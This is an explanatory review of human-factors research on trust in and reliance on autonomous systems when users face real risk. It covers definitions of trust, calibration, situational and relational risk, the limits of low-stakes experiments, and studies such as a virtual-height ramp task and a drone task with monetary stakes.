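# Trust in autonomous systems when the user bears real risk

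## What does it mean to trust a machine that could get you hurt?

Trust in automation is a branch of human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in this field examine when people rely on automatic systems and whether that reliance is justified. Much of their work concerns autonomous systems, which choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. They have looked at cars, aircraft, factory controls, service robots and weapons.

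The harm a failure can cause varies widely across these machines. A music service that chooses the next song is autonomous in this sense, and when it chooses badly, the listener skips the song. Some fighter aircraft carry software that takes control from the pilot and flies the aircraft away from the ground when a crash looks imminent. If that software fails to act, or acts at the wrong moment, the pilot can die. The listener and the pilot might both rate their trust in their systems as six on a scale of one to seven, but the pilot is accepting a much greater risk. They differ in vulnerability, which is exposure to harm or loss if the system fails.

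### Vulnerability in the standard definitions

This research often uses two definitions of trust. The older one comes from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, and it holds whether or not that person can watch or control them. Mayer and colleagues had managers and employees in mind. For them, being vulnerable implies having something important to lose. They also cited Kee and Knox (1970), who argued that nobody can study trust properly unless something meaningful is at stake and the person trusting knows it.

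*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a piece of automation. Lee and See add that trust is not involved when someone does not depend on the agent for anything connected with their goals.

By either definition, the music listener hardly trusts the recommender at all. But vulnerability can be slight. Hannibal (2022), in *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation*, argues that vulnerability is a precondition of trust, and looked for it using online scenarios in which a robot helped people shop for clothes and committed a small breach concerning money, privacy or transparency. Participants felt vulnerable, and the feeling correlated with how they rated their trust. In a follow-up on the privacy breach, however, felt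 vulnerability correlated only slightly with whether people would consider dealing with the robot again. So shopping can involve enough vulnerability for the definitions to apply. Neither definition specifies how much vulnerability trust requires, or gives any reason to expect people to treat a shopping robot that commits a small breach the way they treat a machine that could kill them.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

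Reliance is behaviour, such as following a system's advice, leaving it switched on or not checking its work. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver whose car has kept its lane for a year believes the lane-keeping works, feels at ease with it, intends to leave it on, and does so. For Lee and See, her trust is the feeling of ease. Mayer and colleagues place trust one step later, at the intention, because they treat it as a willingness, which is closer to a plan than to a feeling. They also separate trust from the act, because a person who is willing to take a risk is not exposed to it until they act on that willingness. Mayer and colleagues call this step risk taking in relationship, and a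 person can fill in a trust questionnaire without having taken it.

Some papers blur the distinction between trust and reliance by calling reliance "trust behaviour". Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) note this usage in *How Can I Trust You?* and describe how drivers rely on a car that can drive itself for stretches, by keeping the automation on and watching the road less.

People can trust a machine without using it, or use it without trusting it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Mayer and colleagues describe how people can cooperate without trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she does not trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for betraying her, or because she has no alternative. An observer might well mistake her cooperation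 for trust, and could easily make the same mistake about a soldier who uses a machine under orders.

Whether trust is a good thing depends on what the machine can do. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how well it performs. Overtrust is more trust than the performance warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. They open their review with examples of what can go wrong. Pilots failed to take manual control while the autopilot flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See attribute the first two cases to misplaced trust. That may be right, but an accident record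 shows only that people relied on a system, and their trust has to be inferred. A crew that fails to intervene may trust the equipment or may not have noticed the problem.

Calibration also involves resolution and functional specificity. A person's trust has good resolution if it rises and falls with real differences in capability, and poor resolution if it barely responds to large ones. It has functional specificity if it attaches to particular functions, so that a driver might trust the cruise control and doubt the automatic braking. Both depend on people being able to tell how good the machine is, and mostly they have to guess. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) separates a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a person perceives, and points out that researchers have barely explored how people get from one to the other. People can learn from experience.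 In the model of Mayer and colleagues, the outcome of each act of trust feeds back into the truster's view of the other party, which then shapes the next decision. This feedback works badly where a failure can be fatal, because the user sees a long run of successes, and the one failure that would correct a pilot's overtrust may kill the pilot.

### Situational and relational risk

The machinery safety standard ISO 12100, which Ebinger and colleagues quote, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Engineers usually multiply the two.

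Suppose a car's automatic braking fails once in every 1,000 emergency stops. In a car park a failure means a bruise; call that one day of lost health. On a motorway it means a serious crash; call that 5,000 days. The risk per emergency stop is then

- in the car park, 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001 days;
- on the motorway, 1/1,000 × 5,000 = 5 days.

The engineers would have to cut failures to one in five million to make the motorway stop as safe as the one in the car park. Multiplying the chance of harm by its severity also hides differences between risks. An even chance of losing ten days gives an expected loss of five days, the same as a small chance of a ruinous crash, but few people would regard the two as equivalent.

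The example shows a gap in the idea of calibration. A driver who believes that the brakes work 999 times in 1,000 has perfectly calibrated trust in both places, but she would be unwise to rely on them equally. Calibration compares trust with performance and does not account for the stakes (the size of the loss), so people need more than good calibration to decide when to rely on a machine.

Mayer and colleagues treat the risk a person perceives in a situation as a threshold. The person acts if their trust in the other party exceeds it, and holds back if the risk is greater. Behaviour can therefore change while trust stays the same. A driver who lets the car brake for her in a car park may keep her foot over the brake pedal on the motorway, even though her opinion of the automatic braking hasn't changed. The rule is only a sketch, because Mayer and colleagues give no common unit for comparing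 an attitude with a danger. They limit perceived risk to the gains and losses that have nothing to do with the particular party the person might trust. Anything the person thinks about that party already counts as part of their trust.

Later researchers kept the division and gave each side its own kind of risk. Situational risk is the danger in the circumstances, whoever or whatever is in control. Relational risk is the danger a person sees in relying on this particular system. Flying low through mountains at night is a situational risk because it is dangerous with any pilot and any software. A pilot's worry that the software will take over the controls in the middle of a manoeuvre concerns relational risk.

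Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022), in *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, built a model of trust around this distinction. Their premise is that people need trust only when there is risk, or when they believe there is. In the model, three risk components interact with trust: perceived situational risk, such as that of a dangerous road; perceived relational risk, such as that of a car that seems dangerous; and risk-taking propensity, a person's general readiness to take chances. In the research they drew on, which they describe as limited, the presence of risk and the amount of situational risk people perceive affect how much they rely on the automation, while perceived relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust itself.

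Risk-taking propensity helps explain why two people who see the same road and the same car still choose differently. It is easy to confuse with the propensity to trust, which is a general willingness to trust others. Mayer and colleagues treat the two as separate traits in their model, with the propensity to trust stable across situations and risk-taking propensity more changeable.

The two perceived risks may not be cleanly separable. In *No Risk No Trust*, Li, Holthausen and colleagues (2019) measured both in automated driving. They first designed nine driving scenarios and found that participants judged risk by the type of traffic and by abnormal vehicle behaviour. They then varied both the situation and what participants heard beforehand about the automation's reliability. People reported the most trust and the least relational risk when the system was introduced as highly reliable and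 when the driving situation was low in risk. The effect of the introduction is unsurprising, but the effect of the situation makes the two risks harder to separate, because danger on the road seems to have affected how people judged the car. They may have reasoned, sensibly, that automation copes worse in heavy traffic. Alternatively, relational risk and trust may be nearly the same judgement, measured in opposite directions by two questionnaires. A strong negative correlation between them fits either explanation.

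High situational risk can make people rely on automation less or more. A driver in thick fog may take the wheel because a failure would be so dangerous, or leave the automation on because she can see even less than its sensors can detect. Mayer and colleagues list a person's alternatives among the factors that determine what trust leads to, and in an emergency those alternatives may all be bad.

### Whether trust is the right word

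Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust requires the truster to perceive the other party as acting with volition, a condition that people who apply the definition to machines tend to overlook. Mayer and colleagues write that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. By this definition, whether someone can trust a self-driving car depends on whether they see it as more like an employee or more like the rain.

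*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) takes a related distinction from the philosopher Annette Baier, who separated disappointment at a failed expectation from betrayal. A climber relies on her rope and trusts the partner who holds it. If her partner lets go to answer the phone, he has wronged her and she can resent him, but it would make no sense to resent the rope for snapping. Another philosopher, Lars Hertzberg, describes the difference in terms of judgement. A person who relies on someone remains the judge of what the other does, whereas a person who trusts lets the other's judgement replace their own.

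Wacquez and colleagues argue that a robot cannot be a party to trust between persons. It makes no commitment in return, and it has no point of view that anyone could defer to. Nobody can sensibly demand that it treat them as they deserve. It also cannot betray anyone, because betrayal on their account requires both self-interest and an intention to harm. Requiring an intention to harm seems too strong, since a sentry who falls asleep on watch betrays the people he is guarding without wishing them any harm. But the sentry has broken an obligation, and a machine has no obligations, so the conclusion may hold even under a better account of betrayal.

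There are several ways to argue against this view. Wacquez and colleagues acknowledge studies in which people held robots to normative expectations and reacted to a breach much as they would to a person's, with some differences in how they saw failures of competence and failures of integrity. Many of those studies used scripted scenarios, often in online videos, and feeling betrayed does not show that a betrayal occurred. Another argument draws on Hertzberg's account. A pilot who leaves the collision software on has decided in advance that its calculation will override hers in the last second before impact. She has surrendered her judgement, even if the software has none of its own. A third argument is that people can trust or distrust the institutions that design robots and put them into use. If a manufacturer hides a known fault, the pilot can complain that the manufacturer betrayed her.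 Wacquez and colleagues themselves recommend a broader notion of trust, as a practical and largely unreflective way of engaging with the world, which can include machines.

The dispute affects what counts as a good reason to depend on a machine. If people can only rely on machines, the reasons are facts about performance, such as how often the system fails and under what conditions. If they can trust machines in the fuller sense, character and commitment would count too, and some writers on autonomous weapons hold that trust on the battlefield has to resemble trust in a person. Military planners already use the language of comradeship. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2022), a paper on US Army plans, describes autonomous agents that soldiers now perceive as tools but that may become interdependent members of a team.

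Some human-factors researchers argue that trust may not be a useful construct at all, and the state of its measurement gives them some support. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of HAI Trust Questionnaires*, describe a proliferation of constructs, models and questionnaires, with highly variable validation. They also write that everyone agrees on the importance of trust for acceptance, continued use and teamwork, which overstates the agreement. Theories built explicitly on risk have also had mixed results. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, used game theory to represent trust, and report that their own experiments partly support the framework and partly conflict with it. Lee and See point out that workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation also affect reliance, so saying that a user left a system on because she trusted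 it can obscure her actual reasons.

A milder criticism accepts trust as a construct but questions what designers should do with it. *Trusting Automation* holds that they should support a continuing process of trusting, through automation that responds to the people who work with it, rather than try to maximise trust or even calibrate it. Lee and See defend the older approach by citing workplace and laboratory studies in which people tended to rely on automation they trusted and reject automation they did not. These findings seem reason enough to keep measuring trust. But where someone could get hurt, relying on the automation is what exposes them to harm, so a trust score is useful mainly to the extent that it predicts what people will do.

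### Who bears the risk

In Mayer and colleagues' definition, the person who trusts is also the person who stands to lose. The pilot with the collision software fits this definition exactly because she decides whether to leave it on and she is in the aircraft. With other systems, especially weapons, one person can make the decision while another faces the danger.

The operator, the person who uses the system, may be inside it, next to it or far away. A distant operator can trust a machine a great deal while facing little physical risk if it fails. Comrades are in danger if an armed vehicle misses an enemy or mistakes them for one, and they may have had no say in bringing it along. Nearby civilians are also vulnerable, because other people trust the machine. By the standard definitions, the civilians themselves are not trusting it, since nobody has asked whether they are willing to accept the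 risk.

A commander who orders soldiers to use an autonomous system chooses to rely on it on their behalf, and often stays out of its reach. The commander may still be vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues count a supervisor who hands an important account to an employee as taking a risk, because the supervisor will face the repercussions if the employee mishandles it. A commander can lose the battle or a career, and will have to live with having sent people to their deaths. These losses are important, but they differ in kind from the ones the soldiers face. The order also makes the operator's behaviour weaker evidence of trust, since a soldier who has no choice about using a system may rely on it completely without trusting it.

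Several of these people can bear the risk at once, and making one safer can endanger another. If engineers set a weapon to hold fire whenever its identification of a target is uncertain, it is less likely to harm civilians but also less likely to protect the soldiers who depend on it.

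## Why can studies with little at stake mislead?

Much of what researchers know about trust in machines comes from studies of people who had little to lose. Participants sat in a laboratory or at a browser at home, and if the machine was wrong, they scored a few points fewer. Standard definitions of trust involve vulnerability, and these people were barely vulnerable, so it is doubtful how much we can learn about trust from their behaviour. Some researchers have therefore tried to build risk into their experiments.

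### Ways of creating a risk

The easiest way to simulate risk in a study is to give participants a cover story. Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2017) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy while an automated tool and a human adviser gave them conflicting information. Pearson (2016) describes the participants as undergraduates with an average age of 19 who took part for course credit. The soldiers were imaginary, and a student who chose badly came to no harm.

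A story that raises the danger can also change other things. The convoy task developed from an experiment by Lyons and Stokes (2012), and Pearson points out that the human adviser in that experiment may have given inconsistent recommendations. If the adviser's routes looked worse when the danger was high, participants had a reason unrelated to the stakes to prefer the machine.

Other experimenters tell one group that anyone who performs poorly will have to stay longer or repeat the session for no extra pay, and tell the other group nothing. The participants themselves bear this risk, but they stand to lose only some free time, and sometimes not even that, because experimenters do not always carry out the threat.

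Money is a real stake, though usually a small one. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, paid each participant €7 for taking part and up to €8 more for good performance in a simulated chemical plant. They judged about 195 containers in the two main blocks while also handling orders, so the bonus came to a few cents per decision. Everyone kept the €7 however badly they performed, so carelessness could only reduce their bonus.

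Virtual reality comes closest to bodily danger. In one experiment, participants walk along a virtual ramp that appears to hang either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. An automated aid helps diagnose the conditions outside so that they can choose the right protective coating for the ramp. After a wrong choice the ramp cracks, and participants who don't get back in time seem to fall for a second and a half before the picture turns white. A virtual drop can produce some of the same reactions as a real one, even in people who know they are standing on the laboratory floor and can take the headset off. For safety, the experimenters exclude anyone with a clinical fear of heights, so the sample omits people who might have reacted most strongly.

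### Why nobody gets hurt

A machine failure cannot injure anyone in these experiments because ethics boards do not allow it. In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) report that a reviewer criticized their earlier work on the grounds that trust requires people to perceive a risk or have something at stake. They answer that a board is unlikely to approve a scenario with a real hazard. They also could not pretend that there was one, since telling people they are about to meet an unsafe robot could cause unwarranted stress.

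Ethics boards approve dangerous research when the potential benefits are large enough, as in trials of new drugs. Researchers would find it much harder to justify risking injury to a student to learn whether she would obey a faulty robot, particularly when they can study pilots and soldiers who already face danger at work.

Salem and colleagues also doubt that participants would feel at risk even if the hazard were real. Participants know that they are in an approved study at an established university, which alone may make them feel safe. Their behavior would then reflect trust in the university more than trust in the machine.

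Their own experiment suggests how much this can matter. Forty people came to a house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend, and found only the friend's robot at home. The robot worked properly for some of them, but for the others it carried out their choices incorrectly and drove the wrong way. It then asked everyone to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and log in to the friend's laptop with a password it supplied. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but were no less willing to do what it asked.

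When Salem and colleagues asked for reasons, 26 of the 40 said, in effect, that they had just followed instructions. Eight mentioned being in an experiment, and the researchers suspect that more had the same thought, because they never asked about it directly. Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. It is hard to know from these answers whether the same people would let a faulty robot throw away a real friend's post.

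Demand characteristics are cues that lead participants to guess what a study is about or what the experimenter wants from them. Researchers often assume that such guesses distort only questionnaire answers. According to *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, they therefore often fail to control for demand characteristics in computer studies, especially when the outcome is an objective measure such as performance. In Salem's experiment, however, the guesses may have affected what people did more than how they rated the robot.

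Poston, Lucas and colleagues (2016), in *Does the Safety Demand Characteristic Influence Human-Robot Interaction?*, tested the effect of participants' assumption that a study is safe. They gave 19 people consent forms that described different levels of risk, and a distracting task to hide the study's purpose. They expected people with the more alarming form to feel less safe and to see the robot differently. They report that participants did view features of the robot differently depending on the risk they perceived. With 19 people this is only a hint, and how people saw the robot may have little to do with whether they would rely on it.

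### When checking is not worth the trouble

Even if a participant takes the risk seriously, or at least wants the bonus, her behaviour may reveal little about her trust, because checking a machine takes effort. A simple model with invented figures illustrates why.

An aid is right 98% of the time. Checking its answer catches 90% of its errors and costs one unit of effort. If an uncaught error costs L units, a person who never checks has an expected cost of 0.02 × L. A person who always checks pays 1 unit and still misses a tenth of the errors, which gives an expected cost of 1 + 0.002 × L. Checking therefore pays only if

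1 < 0.018 × L,

which means that the loss has to exceed about 56 units. At a loss of 10, checking saves 0.18 units on average and costs 1, so a sensible person does not bother. At a loss of 10,000, the same effort saves 180 units.

An experimenter who watches someone accept every answer unchecked when an error would lose her 10 units might record a high level of trust, or even overtrust. But the participant may just be saving effort, and she could behave the same way even if she thought rather poorly of the aid. A second participant might believe that the aid is right only 90% of the time. For him, checking is worthwhile once the loss exceeds about 11 units. The costs each of them expects are as follows.

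| Loss from an error | Believes 98% right: no check | Believes 98% right: check | Believes 90% right: no check | Believes 90% right: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 1.06 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 21 | 1,000 | 101 |

At a loss of 10 neither participant checks, and at 10,000 both do. They behave differently only at losses from about 11 to 56, where the more suspicious participant checks and the other doesn't. Very low stakes can therefore hide a difference in trust, and so can very high stakes if checking is cheap.

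Real people do not do this arithmetic, and they can check more or less thoroughly, so their behaviour will change more gradually than the model predicts. The model also treats checking as safe, but it may not be safe for a crew under attack.

People seem to weigh effort against its benefits in roughly this way. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 recent experiments on how people use AI advice. They report that people are less likely to accept bad advice when a correct answer matters a lot to them. As an example, they contrast writing an email to a boss, which might look unprofessional, with judging the sentiment of a tweet.

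The same review shows that most current experiments could not detect people saving effort in this way. In 20 of the 22, participants made the decision themselves, then saw the advice, and could then change their minds. This design lets researchers tell whether the advice changed the decision. But a participant who has already worked out her own answer has done most of the work of checking the advice. A radiologist or radar operator who sees the machine's answer first can skip that work, and the two-step design cannot show whether they would.

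### Whether the attitude leads to the behaviour

If low stakes weaken the link between trust and reliance, researchers should be able to detect this statistically, usually with a mediation analysis. They vary some property of a machine, typically how often it is right, and test whether that property affects behaviour by changing trust. For it to do so, people must trust a more reliable machine more, and their trust must help predict what they do even after controlling for the machine's reliability.

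Bustamante (2009) looked for this path in people's responses to alarms and, according to Wiczorek and Manzey, found little evidence of it. Wiczorek and Manzey then looked for it in their simulated chemical plant. An alarm was meant to flag containers whose contents had the wrong molecular weight, and the 56 participants had to decide whether to order a repair without being able to check the alarm. The alarm was correct 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the times it went off, depending on which of five groups the participant was in.

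People's estimates of the alarm's reliability correlated fairly strongly with how often they responded to it (r = 0.65). Their trust ratings correlated less strongly with their responses (r = 0.35), and the analysis found no mediation by trust. Oddly, trust was lowest in the group whose alarm was right half the time, and somewhat higher in the group whose alarm was nearly always wrong. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarm was, which makes sense because a person can ignore an alarm that is nearly always wrong with some confidence.

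They conclude that participants were working out the most efficient strategy instead of acting on trust. The results support this only in part. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so a participant who cared only about points should have ordered a repair whenever the alarm was more likely to be right than wrong. Response rates did jump from the 50% group to the 70% group, where they exceeded 90%. But in the groups with the worst alarms, people responded about as often as they thought the alarm was right, although they would have scored better by ignoring it every time. Either they were calculating badly or they were doing something besides calculating.

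Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, proposed that trust affects behaviour only when people face an obvious choice and some risk. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while a warning system helped them with a second task. The system was right either 90% or 60% of the time. Half of the participants heard that they would have to stay longer without extra pay if they performed poorly. A questionnaire divided trust into beliefs about how well the system performs, how it works and why its designers built it.

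Across the whole sample, trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance (responding when the alarm sounds). When the researchers analysed the components of trust and the two groups separately, beliefs about the system's purpose mediated this effect only in the group under threat. Beliefs about its process mediated the effect of false alarms on what people did while the system was silent, again only in that group. Missed events also changed people's behaviour, but the evidence favoured no mediation by trust.

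This is the best support for the view that trust attitudes guide behaviour only when something is at stake, but it is weaker than it looks. Chancey's earlier dissertation on the experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), puts half the sample, 44 people, in each risk group. With so few people, a mediation analysis could miss a modest effect in the low-risk group. Participants also risked only a longer afternoon in the laboratory. If so mild a threat can connect trust with behaviour, stakes may matter a great deal, but the experiment can't show what happens when people could die. In the checking model, the connection disappears again once the loss is large enough for everyone to check.

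Other results do not fit the strict version of the claim. Chancey's *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics* reports an earlier experiment with 44 people, in which trust partly explained why people agreed more often with a more reliable system, though not how quickly they reacted. Wiczorek and Manzey cite simulator research by Lees and Lee (2007), *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, as evidence that trust and responses are closely related, even though a crash in a simulator injures no one. Wiczorek and Manzey also have another explanation for their own null result. Their participants could not compare an alarm with the underlying data, so they could not learn how the system worked, and such understanding may be part of what makes trust affect behaviour.

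Trust can predict behaviour when little is at stake, but not reliably. A low-stakes experiment that measures only trust or only behaviour therefore provides weak evidence about the other.

### Participants and machines

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks). The samples were fairly large, averaging about 309 people, so the weakness is who took part. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and about half of the papers acknowledge such limits.

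A crowd worker whose income depends on finishing quickly has an extra reason not to check. In the model's terms, each unit of effort costs her a lot and her loss is close to zero. A professional also brings training, habits and a reputation to protect, which could lead to more checking or less. A pilot may check more than a student because of her training, or less because the system has worked on every flight she can remember.

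Seven of the 22 experiments used simulated AI, meaning the researchers imitated a system instead of running one. This let them decide exactly when the machine failed. But a real system's errors may cluster in certain conditions, such as fog or situations its designers did not foresee, and an experienced user can learn to expect them there. A participant who sees errors scattered arbitrarily through a list of questions has no such pattern to learn.

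Studies can also mislead because participants use a machine only briefly. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have done little work on how reliance develops over time. If a participant uses an aid that is right 98% of the time for 50 decisions, the chance that she never sees it fail is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. With a machine that fails once in 10,000 uses, almost nobody would see a failure in an afternoon. Experimenters who want to study responses to failure therefore use machines that fail often, such as Chancey and Handley's warning system, which was wrong in four cases out of ten in one condition. The responses of people who have just watched a machine fail repeatedly are a poor guide to how a pilot would respond when software that has worked for years fails.

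### Doubtful questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from one to seven. *Positive bias in the trust in automated systems survey* (2019) counts at least 100 reports that used the scale unaltered and warns of a possible bias towards positive answers. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of psychological scales criticise its development. Jian and colleagues tested single words and then turned them into statements without reporting how, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements.

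Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and two universities reported more favorable results for a trust scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). In each of two studies, 270 online participants read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. Those who read about a system that performed well, or behaved with integrity, gave it clearly higher trust scores. Statistical models that included the scores explained more than 70% of the variation in whether people said they would use the system. This is good evidence that the scale measures something coherent. But the studies measured intentions toward systems that participants had only read about, and nobody had to ride in a self-driving car.

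Different trust questionnaires may also measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the Jian scale with the one Chancey and Handley used and found them only weakly related. So when one team's mediation analysis finds that trust affects behaviour and another's does not, the stakes may have differed, or the teams may have measured different attitudes under the same name.

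Some questions may also make no sense to the people who answer them. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) showed 78 people online a story about a robot that offers to lead them out of a smoke-filled office, and let them mark questionnaire items as not applicable. Those who rated the robot's sincerity and ethics marked on average 34% of the items as inapplicable to robots in general, compared with about 7% for items on capability and reliability. Nearly half marked "principled", "truthful" and "benevolent" as inapplicable. Most questionnaires don't offer this option, so people have to choose a number. Overall scores held up well in the study, but a four out of seven for honesty may come from someone who finds the robot fairly honest or someone who thinks the question makes no sense.

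### What should carry over

An experiment with almost nothing at stake can still establish cause and effect. If researchers randomly assign people to two versions of an aid, and everyone faces the same trivial stakes, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the aid. Lees and Lee used a driving simulator in this way to separate two kinds of unwanted collision warning. False alarms came at random, and drivers could make no sense of them. Unnecessary alarms came when the software classified a situation as hazardous and the driver disagreed. The two kinds affected trust and compliance differently, which is useful for designers to know. On a public road, researchers could not schedule such warnings without endangering people, and they would struggle to separate the warnings' effects from other influences.

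Findings about what people can perceive and understand are the most likely to hold when the risk is real. If an attentive person cannot tell from a display whether a system is working, they will not be able to tell when they are afraid either. Findings about how people learn a system's reliability should also carry over. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants formed a roughly correct idea of how reliable their alarm was from 100 practice containers with feedback, although they underestimated the best alarms and overestimated the worst. Such learning does not seem to require danger, though stress or a lack of feedback could disrupt it. The direction of a strong effect should usually hold too. For example, people will probably rely more on a system that they have seen succeed more often, as long as the stakes leave them a real choice.

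How often people check advice, and what share of them follow bad advice, depend on the consequences they face from an error and the effort needed to catch one. Both change outside the laboratory, so rates measured there may not hold elsewhere. Remedies for low effort may not transfer either. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved people's use of it. But it may do little for a pilot, who already has every reason to think hard.

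Null results deserve the most suspicion. In the checking model, when an error loses the user 10 units, raising the aid's reliability from 90% to 98% changes nobody's behaviour, and an experimenter could easily conclude that people do not care how reliable the aid is. If an error lost the user 30 units, the same improvement would lead people to stop checking.

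## Does raising the stakes change how far people rely on a machine?

People who accept a machine's answers because little is at stake should become more careful when an error would hurt. Few researchers have tested this directly by giving people the same machine at two levels of risk. In most of their experiments, people relied on the machine less when the risk was higher, but the effects were moderate, and one pair of researchers found the opposite.

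### Half a metre and 70 metres

In the virtual ramp experiment, 65 people played operators of a transmitter station on another planet. A capsule carried them to a part of the station that had frozen, and they had to walk out along the ramp to reset that part by hand. The atmosphere could be harmless or damage the ramp in any of six ways, each requiring a different coating. Participants could work out the right coating from four readings inside the capsule: electricity, temperature, radiation and acidity. Meanwhile, they listened to a voice calling out numbers and pressed a trigger when they heard their own.

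Each person used one of two aids. The information aid, used by 31 people, reported whether something was wrong and whether the cause was chemical or energetic. That left three possible conditions, so its users still had to take two readings to identify the right one. The decision aid, used by the other 34, gave the exact condition and the liquids to mix for the coating. Its users could walk out without taking any readings, although properly checking a reported problem took the same two readings.

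Both aids were always right. The researchers told participants only that the aid was very reliable and that they should always verify its diagnosis for their own safety. Everyone made 32 crossings in blocks of four, alternating between near the ground and high above it, so the researchers could compare each person's behaviour at the two heights.

Height had no detectable effect on stated trust, whether measured by a version of the Jian questionnaire or by a single rating from 0 to 100%. Trust rose over the session as people watched the aid succeed. Users of the decision aid began more sceptical than the others but ended about equally trusting.

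Height changed people's behaviour, but mainly among those who had the decision aid. They took more of the necessary readings at 70 metres than at half a metre, and spent longer deciding. People with the information aid took about as many readings at either height, because they could not finish a diagnosis without them.

The researchers report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation in a measure that one factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. Height had an effect of 0.10 on the readings people took and 0.06 on the time they spent deciding. The difference in how the two groups responded to height had an effect size of 0.06 for the readings and about the same for decision time, where it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

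At a height of half a metre, users of the decision aid took fewer of the necessary readings than the other group, by 0.94 standard deviations. At 70 metres the difference was 0.69. The researchers had predicted that it would disappear at 70 metres, but it shrank by only about a quarter.

Crossings also took longer at 70 metres, by about four seconds with the decision aid and two with the information aid. Some of the extra time may have come from walking more carefully. Decision time is better evidence because the researchers stopped measuring it before anyone stepped onto the ramp.

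In Mayer and colleagues' model, behaviour can change in this way while trust stays the same. But Li and colleagues found that people reported less trust in automated driving when the traffic situation was riskier. The two results may be compatible, because automation may cope worse in difficult traffic, which could give people a reason to trust it less. Height made the consequences of an error worse but gave people no reason to expect more errors from the aid, since an atmosphere is no harder to diagnose at 70 metres than at half a metre.

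The finding about trust is a null result, but the researchers recruited only enough people to detect medium effects, so they could have missed a small one. The finding about behaviour is also open to doubt, because everyone experienced both heights and could easily have guessed that the researchers expected more caution at the greater one. The researchers also excluded three people who never took a reading on any crossing. All three probably had the decision aid, since the other aid was of little use without readings. If so, including them would have made the average effect of height on the decision-aid group's readings about 8% smaller.

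Although everyone knew that the fall was simulated, participants rated the ramp as clearly riskier at 70 metres, and one person stopped after a first look from that height. This sense of risk faded during the session, mostly at 70 metres, because the lower ramp had never felt very risky. Participants' caution seems to have lasted longer than their fear. At half a metre, users of the decision aid checked it less and less in the later blocks, but the researchers saw no such clear drop at 70 metres. They still expect the effect to weaken as people get used to a danger, and an operator who faces the same danger every day has far longer to do so than these participants had.

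The aids never failed, so the extra checking had no errors to catch. The experiment can't show whether the more careful participants would have noticed a wrong diagnosis in time.

### Ten dollars and 40 dollars

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report for the US Air Force, which funded the work, describes an experiment at George Mason University in which participants risked real but only financial losses. Thirty people each received $50, then spent seven minutes keeping enemy targets out of a no-fly zone in a computer simulation. Each participant guarded one area with four drones, while an autonomous partner guarded the adjacent area with four more. Participants who missed a set score lost $10 in one group and $40 in the other. Shaw based these amounts on Harinck and colleagues (2007), from which he concluded that $40 was enough to produce loss aversion,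 the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

Participants could also intervene by destroying enemies in the partner's area, and Shaw treats frequent intervention as a sign of low trust. The $40 group intervened more often than the $10 group. Fewer enemies entered the no-fly zone in the $40 group, but its scores were not significantly higher.

Shaw concludes that people at high risk may rely on automation too little and give themselves unnecessary work. That fits the scores but not the incursions, which Shaw also uses as the measure of performance. The points system may explain this difference. Destroying a red enemy in the partner's area earned 50 points if the partner did it, but only 30 if the participant stepped in. An enemy that got through took 30 points off the score.

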